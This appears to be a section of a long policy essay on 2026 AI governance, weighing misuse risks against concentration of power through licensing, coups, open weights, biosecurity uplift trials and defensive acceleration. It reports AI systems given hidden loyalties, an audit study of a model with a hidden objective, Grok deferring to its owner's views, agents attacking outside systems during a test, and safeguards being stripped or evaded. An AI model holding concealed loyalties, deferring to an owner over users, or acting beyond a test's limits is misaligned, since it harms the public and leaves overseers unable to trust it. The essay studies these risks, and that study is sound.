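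Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

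David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to label a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year.

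The legal basis was uncertain too. Officials probably relied on export rules for sensitive technology, which let them impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. Rozenshtein considers this plausible, but points out that people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, and that export controls haven't traditionally covered foreign customers of online software. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also questions whether export rules fit such an order.

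After more than two weeks of talks, the government relented, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. By then OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The government approved a broad launch of the models in July.

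*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to compulsory licensing. Londoño (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, also called the export controls questionable. The newsletter Transformer described the result as the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

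The government finished its voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, had warned that under secret rules a president could give his own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party. The Center had no evidence that anyone had done this, but secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect.

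The government's next big step, the White House Accord, was much gentler. Trump and six companies agreed on it on 29 September, and the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

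### Fear of government or need for law

The withdrawal of Fable gives good reason to fear that governments abuse their powers, even if the danger was real. Officials acted against one company they were already in dispute with, relied on evidence the public couldn't examine, and had published no standard that the company could have met beforehand. Anthropic faced a new rule after it had released its product, whereas builders of nuclear reactors faced rule changes during construction.

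It also undermines the idea that companies stay free unless Congress passes a licensing law. A writer in Just Security argued in June that courts would immediately block any permit system that had no basis in statute. Yet Anthropic complied within hours, and OpenAI accepted limits on its own release. A company that needs government contracts, or expects to release another model in three months, has reasons to cooperate even if it might win in court.

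Informal control also made American companies look less reliable. Lawfare reported that the day after Anthropic withdrew its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware. By the end of June, some people in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

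Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to set clear rules. The Center would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but the president would have to disclose the decision, and the company could challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overrule it.

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026).

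The draft was also weaker than Amodei's public proposal. In June he proposed that the government authorise and inspect private evaluators, but the draft did not require them to have a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei's outline of 30 November again called for licensed testers and left states mostly free to pass stricter laws. People who accuse Anthropic of shaping regulation to suit itself can fairly cite the difference between its public proposal and its private draft.

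The requirement to go to court is easier to defend, since it would have made officials prove their case against Fable to a judge. But the "imminent" standard may be too strict. A test might show that a model hides its aims from its developers without showing that it will cause a catastrophe soon. Congress could instead let officials block a model for a few weeks on published grounds and require a court's approval for anything longer. It would also have to stop them from using export controls to block models, or officials who couldn't meet the new standard could send another letter.

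## Misuse or concentration of power as the central danger

Any rule about access to powerful AI involves a trade-off, because spreading the technology gives more people the means to do harm, while restricting it gives the few who keep it power over everyone else. For example, a government that can withdraw an AI model from the public can keep it away from criminals, but its officials then decide who may keep using it. People who mainly fear misuse tend to accept closed models and licences. Those who mainly fear concentration of power want open-weight models and many competitors, and some of them see safety measures themselves as the threat.

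### How risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose *n* people or groups have AI that could help them cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance *p* of causing one in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is Taleb's formula for repeated risks, with many actors in place of one.

| Yearly chance for each actor | Ten actors | Ten thousand actors |
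|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 1% |

The formula leaves out defence. If defenders stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, each actor's yearly chance would fall from 0.01% to 0.0001%, and the combined yearly risk from ten thousand actors would fall from 63% to 1%. The formula also leaves out deterrence, although fear of punishment does little to stop someone who expects to die in the attack.

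The least realistic assumption is that attackers succeed or fail independently. An attacker who succeeds shows others how to do it, and fixing a shared weakness can stop many attackers at once. If ten thousand actors always succeeded or failed together, the yearly risk would be only 0.01%, but the world might face ten thousand successful attacks in the same year.

Here *n* is the number of AI users who want to kill on a large scale, not the total number of users. If a billion people used AI and one in a million of them wanted to do this, *n* would be a thousand, and not all of those people would have the patience or the money.

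### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could build a nuclear bomb by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, and where few cities would last long as a result.

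His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent acts that almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that some would use a black ball. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

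If one person can destroy a city, punishing him afterwards isn't enough. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost roughly 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He doesn't recommend building it and warns that it could make a tyranny permanent.

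People who want to restrict AI can use this argument to present themselves as defenders of privacy, since governments could inspect a few companies instead of watching billions of people. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, rejects the search for perfect safety. It notes that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists in the years before Edward Snowden's leaks, yet people later concluded that the loss of liberty had not been worth it. These precedents are a good reason to check whether a threat justifies the surveillance, but they don't settle what to do about a threat that could kill 15% of humanity, which no Soviet spy could have done.

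### How a small group could seize power

Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs thousands of people to help. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, and its officers refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. They describe three ways it could happen:

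1. A head of state or a chief executive replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
2. Someone who helps to build an AI system gives it a hidden loyalty, and the system keeps it after a government or an army has adopted it.
3. A few people have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

There is some evidence for the first two. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for his opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects. The company said it hadn't intended this and changed the chatbot's instructions. An accident like this is far less serious than a coup, but it shows how easily a system can come to defer to its owner.

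In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only put questions to the model, failed. Outside auditors may therefore miss a hidden loyalty unless the company gives them much more access than its customers have.

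A coup would still be difficult if rival companies, courts and armed forces had AI of similar strength. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want several independent groups to have access to the most advanced systems, though they don't conclude that everyone should have the model weights. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and outsiders to audit the models for hidden loyalties.

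Restricting access to powerful AI can reduce the danger of misuse but increase the danger of a coup. Suppose that ten people control the most powerful AI, with a 5% chance each year that one of them seizes power, and that wide access would remove this risk because others could resist. If wide access meant ten thousand actors, each with a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, restricting access to the ten would cut the total yearly risk from 63% to about 5%. If each actor's chance were 0.0001%, the same restriction would raise the total from 1% to about 5%. The two policies carry equal risk when each actor's chance is about 0.0005%.

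Nobody knows these probabilities, and the harms aren't equal. People might outlive a dictatorship or recover from an attack that killed millions. But the calculation explains how two people who fear both dangers can reach opposite conclusions about who should have access.

### Howard's case against restricting models

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, thinks that safety rules would create the imbalance of power that makes a coup possible. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued in four steps:

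1. A general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm.
2. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the full model from the public and sell a limited service based on it.
3. People with the full model can retrain it, study its workings and use it to build better models, so they have far more power than customers do.
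4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, no society can survive such a difference in power, and people who crave power will steal the model or take jobs that give them access to it.

Howard would regulate uses of AI instead of its development. He would hold people liable for the harm they do, protect places such as laboratories, and require disclosure from anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

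Stressing how dangerous AI is doesn't by itself settle the dispute between him and his opponents, because a more capable model gives more power to whoever keeps it private but also lets each person who gets access to it do more harm.

Two of his claims have held up poorly. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful because models do nothing until somebody uses them. In the July 2026 incident, however, OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during a test, before any rule about customers' uses would have applied. He also thought limits on computing power couldn't be enforced because gamers could pool their graphics chips to train a model, but companies still train frontier models in very large data centres, which governments can find.

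Howard trusts openness because he thinks most people aren't "Bad Guys" and will use AI to create and protect. The argument is strong when many defenders can outwork a few attackers, as they often can when looking for faults in shared software. But it's much weaker when one person could release a virus.

Some positions fall between his and a closed frontier. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier. He proposes a well-funded research commons that could compete with them, though he doesn't want openness at all costs.

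### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. In "Gradual Disempowerment", their name for this process, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on.

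If AI does this work more cheaply, each institution has less reason to look after people. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages can ignore voters, much as some governments funded by oil revenue do now. People who have lost their economic importance also have less political influence, and so less chance of passing laws that would restore their economic importance.

This argument extends the worry that companies run by AI will outcompete those that wait for human approval. Each decision to replace a person may be sensible for whoever makes it, so the danger doesn't require a misaligned superintelligence or anyone with bad intentions.

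One objection is that people would still own shares, vote and have AI advisers that could warn them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that property and votes depend on a state that enforces them, and that states have usually extended such rights to people whose cooperation they needed. The history is more mixed, since rich democracies also support pensioners and disabled people who can't work. But most voters in those countries have jobs or expect to be old one day, so it is hard to know what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

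Open-weight models would help little. If everyone had the same excellent AI, companies would still have to replace employees to keep up with competitors. Restricting AI to a few companies wouldn't help either, unless it also slowed the replacement of workers.

### Evidence on biological misuse

Researchers have tested whether AI gives novices dangerous skills, an effect they call uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that imitate the steps for building a virus, using a harmless virus.

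Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% compared with 55%). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial had only nine successes, so it can't rule out a large effect. Compared with the success rate without AI, the results are compatible with anything from a quarter of that rate to 2.6 times it. A later analysis of the same data pooled the tasks and found that the most likely effect was an increase to about 1.4 times the rate without AI.

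AI helped much more with problems solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. About 90% said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

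A natural explanation for the difference is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the trial's records in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that bad advice was also to blame. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, which raises the success rate for the manual work to as much as 41%. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

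A repeat of the trial with current models would therefore probably find more uplift, though nobody knows how much. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory skills. Users with some university training in biology may be more of a worry than complete beginners. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they may gain more, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

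A model's knowledge matters only if the model includes it in its answers. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, found no plans to systematically measure how leading models respond when a user asks for help with an attack.

Biology is also the field where restrictions concentrate power the least. A company gains little control over politics by refusing to give the public detailed help with dangerous viruses, although some vaccine researchers will have to apply for access.

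### Evidence on cyberattacks and propaganda

The choice is harder with hacking, because a group that keeps the best hacking model for itself can use it against everyone else. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. AI did 80–90% of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Those responsible include criminals, suspected state-sponsored groups, state propaganda institutions and people building surveillance systems to identify dissidents. Misuse and concentration of power overlap when a government uses AI to track down its critics.

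The same report describes five cases in biology. In one, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the people in all five cases were scientists, and that no law required the company to block them. It can be very hard to tell a weapons project from legitimate research, and for now a private company makes that decision.

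Anthropic found these users because it monitors what its customers ask. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model that runs on someone's own computers. But a company that can monitor its customers' requests to detect terrorism can also monitor them for other reasons, or a government can force it to.

The evidence on propaganda is less alarming so far. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts and decide when each should comment, share or like a post. Tens of thousands of real accounts interacted with them, but none of their posts went viral. AI has made such campaigns cheaper to run, but not necessarily more persuasive.

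### Evidence on concentration

Control of computing power has moved from governments and universities to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems and reports that companies' share of the computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are rough because the data cover only 10–20% of the world's total.

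Sales are concentrated too. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models in 2025. Menlo, a large investor in Anthropic, ranked that company first with 40%. By the same estimates, OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% in two years. The three companies dominate the market, but none has a secure position. This offers some protection against a single company taking control, but little against all three obeying one government.

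Governments have also put pressure on developers. The Pentagon, for example, tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk because of a dispute early in 2026 over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

The dispute supports both sides of the argument about power. A company resisted a government that wanted tools for mass surveillance, which is the kind of check that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar hope for. But unelected executives were also deciding what an elected government's armed forces could do.

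In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned that AI could help people make biological weapons and that groups including AI companies might use it to seize power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, doesn't doubt Amodei's sincerity, but notes that the measures he calls for fit Anthropic's brand. One of Amodei's safeguards is the constitution that Anthropic writes for Claude, which offers outsiders little protection if the threat comes from Anthropic's own leaders.

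### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that the world must choose between mass surveillance and a few guarded companies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They don't dispute that models can improve quickly, but they argue that a model affects the world only when people adopt it, which happens slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

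On misuse, they argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. An email that asks an employee to open a document may be routine or part of a fraud, depending on who sends it and what the document contains. Defences therefore work better where attacks happen, for example in email filters and in the banks that process payments. Restricting models may also make society more fragile, because if everyone depends on three companies, one flaw or theft affects everyone.

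They call their alternative resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage and recover from an attack, whatever its source. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an earlier article in their newsletter, argued that licences would strengthen AI companies in policy debates by letting them dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. It favoured having academics, companies and non-profits all build and evaluate advanced models, with guardrails for open ones.

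The argument about adoption applies less to attackers. A hospital must test a new system, train its staff and satisfy regulators, while a criminal can use a model on the day it appears. If both get access at the same time, the slow adoption that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor gives attackers a head start.

Resilience also depends on a society surviving the first attack. Nobody can reverse deaths from an engineered pandemic the way a bank can refund stolen money. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that laboratories, hospitals and disease monitoring need strengthening whether or not AI is involved, and that governments may waste the time that restrictions give them. Both points are fair reasons to build defences urgently, but someone who accepts them could still want to delay the release of a dangerous model until the defences are ready.

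### Open-weight models

A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up the power to exclude people, and also the power to stop them.

The American and British governments' AI testing institutes examined one such model, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so with about 20 of the flaws. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

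The gap soon narrowed. In November 2026, the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that an American developer had tested the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and found that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees said anyone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. They also cited public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks that autumn used a hacking tool powered by an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

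Moonshot tried to limit such misuse in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own test on real software flaws. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only a sixth of the improvement over K3, and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%.

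The small effect isn't surprising, because a model that can repair software also has much of the ability needed to attack it. Removing texts about hacking therefore leaves most of that ability in place. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model kept whatever K3 had learned.

Dangerous knowledge stays out of a model longer when developers filter it from the data before the model's first training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data without texts about dangerous biology, then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training.

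Even so, the cost of computing would not stop an attacker. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so retraining a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour would finish in under four hours, for about $7. Finding the right texts and knowing how to use them would be harder. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user gives it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found, encouragingly, that filtering affected larger models more, but it calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

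Developers often defend a release by arguing that it adds little to what people can already download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison in a trial that tested whether Beam would help a novice plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3 would. The trial was too small to produce statistically significant results. The comparison is sensible for one release, but it doesn't limit how much the danger can grow over a series of releases. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original.

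Open weights also spread power less evenly than Howard hoped. K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill the memory of about 19 H100 chips, which together cost around $40 an hour to rent. A small company, a university department or a criminal gang can afford that, but none of them can run a million copies or train a successor, as the largest companies can.

Companies already rely on these models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses a Chinese model in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and would need six months to replace one. Both companies run the models without paying the developers. In the parts of the committees' report that Bot Mutiny reviewed for *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees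 didn't accuse either company of breaking any law.

The committees compare this with the Huawei equipment that American telephone companies bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. They accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to copy American models, and warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. This warning applies the worry about hidden loyalties to a foreign power. In August, China's state-run Global Times had dismissed the inquiry in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), quoting experts who called it political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

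The comparison with Huawei is only partly fair. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner accept that a company running a downloaded model on American servers sends far less data to China. Beijing also can't switch that copy off, though it can block the release of later models. The committees cite reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Openness protects people from concentrated power only as long as someone who can afford to train a frontier model chooses to give it away.

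In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, and dismisses the charge that they are "distillation attackers". He attributes the disagreement to different forecasts. People who expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution naturally want all of humanity to share it, while those who think superintelligence may be less than three years away and could destroy the world are naturally appalled that anyone is building it at full speed.

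The House committees' main concern is dependence on China. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American open-weight models in their place. An American model would free Airbnb and DoorDash from relying on Beijing's goodwill. But criminals could download it too, and strip out its safeguards as easily as a Chinese model's.

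## Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023, Buterin proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up protective technologies and preferring those that work without putting anyone in charge. He hopes that making attacks harder will ease the choice between restricting powerful AI and making it widely available. If filtered air slows the spread of viruses and hackers can't break into well-built software, it matters less who has dangerous AI, and governments have less reason to watch everybody.

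In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered what happens if any part of the idea is missing. People who decentralise technology but neglect defence may avoid a dictatorship for a while, but as long as attacks are easy, someone can offer protection in exchange for permanent power. People who want defence under central control forget that the centre can be the danger. His example is Covid, which may have come from government-funded research. People who want defence without faster progress give up technology's benefits, and whoever secretly carries on will overtake them. He grants that restraint has worked so far with nuclear weapons, but doesn't expect it to last.

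Buterin also argues from history that free societies do best where defence is easy. Mountains helped Switzerland keep its weak central government and frequent referendums, and they kept highland peoples in South-East Asia out of reach of lowland states. The open Eurasian steppe produced nothing similar. But a few cases can't establish a rule. Afghanistan's mountains have also worn down invaders, yet the Taliban govern the country. It also matters who can afford the defence, since castles protected medieval lords much better than they protected peasants.

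### An older idea with a new condition

Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risk. He doubted that anyone could block a useful but dangerous technology forever, so he advised people to delay dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. If a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, people will be exposed for five years. Speeding up both by three years doesn't change that, but speeding up only the defence cuts the exposure to two years.

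In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished several ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the dangerous technology safer, as a containment building does for a reactor. It can also limit the harm, as a vaccine does, or replace the dangerous technology, as wind power replaces coal.

Buterin adds the condition that protection must not depend on a central authority. Bostrom's panopticon could count as a defensive technology under the older idea, but d/acc rules it out. Buterin also wants to give engineers something to do. He writes that the AI safety movement mostly tells them to stop, while e/acc tells them they are already heroes. He would tell them to build profitable things but to be more selective about what they build.

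In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen liked how Buterin balances several aims instead of maximising one, but doubted that an appeal to engineers' values would be enough. He argued that companies supply too little safety because it benefits people who don't pay for it, and that Buterin hadn't explained how to change the market.

### Four fields of defence

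Buterin sorts defences into four fields: large-scale physical, biological, cyber and information defence. The first two protect people's bodies and surroundings. Cyber defence covers attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, and information defence covers those where they often disagree.

Large-scale physical defence includes missile shields, but Buterin thinks people underrate infrastructure that keeps working when supplies stop. He expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Solar panels and batteries let a house or clinic run without the grid, and panels now cost about 90% less than in 2010. Chinese factories make most of them, but once installed they work without anyone's permission. Buterin's other example, the Starlink satellite network, fits his condition less well because Musk controls it. Starlink kept Ukraine online after Russia's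 invasion in 2022, but that year Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack.

Biological defence starts with the air. If an infected person releases virus at a steady rate *E* into a room of volume *V*, and clean air replaces the room's air *n* times an hour, the concentration of virus settles at about

E / (nV).

A filter that raises *n* from two to six therefore cuts the concentration by two-thirds. Far-ultraviolet lamps, which emit light with a wavelength of 222 nanometres, can do much more. This light damages microbes but hardly gets past the dead outer layer of human skin. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022) found that such lamps removed bacteria as fast as 184 air changes an hour would.

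Evidence that lamps prevent disease in ordinary buildings is weaker. In 2025 Shoubridge and colleagues reported a trial of an older type of ultraviolet lamp in four Australian care homes. They found no clear effect on their main measure, but another measure showed about 12% fewer respiratory infections. People also catch diseases in rooms without lamps.

If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak twelve days sooner means responding to a sixteenth as many cases. Many countries have tested sewage for known viruses since Covid, but few look routinely for unknown ones, which an attacker might use.

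These measures don't have to be perfect, because their effects multiply. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If cleaner air halves that to 1.5, and 60% of people take precautions that cut their own spread by two-thirds, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. In a story about a pandemic in 2042, Buterin imagines a similar outcome without compulsion, in which pocket air testers warn people when a virus is present and enough people put on masks.

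Much of cyber defence consists of isolating parts of a computer from each other. Browsers commonly run each website in a "sandbox", so a malicious page can't read the user's files, and many phones keep their secret keys in a separate chip. Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee. Engineers write a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a computer checks the proof. The proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 years of human labour. *Contra Scott on SURA* mentions that AI can now prove the Riemann hypothesis, so proofs about software should take far less labour. But a proof doesn't protect against attacks that the specification leaves out.

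Buterin also favours zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. For instance, people can prove that they hold a valid passport without revealing who they are. Thousands of people used Zupass, an application based on these proofs, for tickets at an Ethereum conference in 2023.

All this depends on cryptography that attackers can't break. After the American government warned about encryption in December 2026, Mowshowitz advised readers to upgrade theirs. Anyone who follows Buterin's advice will therefore need systems whose cryptography is easy to replace.

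Information defence includes Community Notes, in which users of X, formerly Twitter, write corrections and rate one another's. An algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the user is, and fᵤfₙ measures how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's. iₙ is the approval that shared politics doesn't explain, and X shows a note only if iₙ is high enough. A note that one side likes and the other dislikes therefore stays hidden.

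Meta began replacing its American fact-checkers with a similar system in 2025. But requiring agreement across political lines limits how many notes appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of the notes people wrote on X between 2021 and early 2025 never appeared.

Buterin admits that he stretches the word "defence" to include some tools that mainly help people agree. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are another of his examples, though he says most attract too little trading.

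### When more effort helps the defender

The offence–defence balance is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending. New technology can change it, but Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that greater effort with the same technology can too. If two small armies face each other across a long border, the attacker can find a gap. Doubling both armies may help the attacker at first, because more soldiers can get through. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

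Garfinkel and Dafoe expected software to follow a similar pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of them, and defenders fix a share *f* of what they find before anyone attacks. Attackers can then use 100 × *p* × (1 − *fp*) flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix a tenth |
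|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 82 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 89 |

When both attackers and defenders get better tools for finding flaws, who benefits depends on how many flaws defenders fix as well as how many they find. If defenders fix everything they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, better tools never help them.

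By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

The steady share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 if the same share applied to 2025. Attackers therefore seem to have gained from the rise in discoveries too, although a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure the damage they caused.

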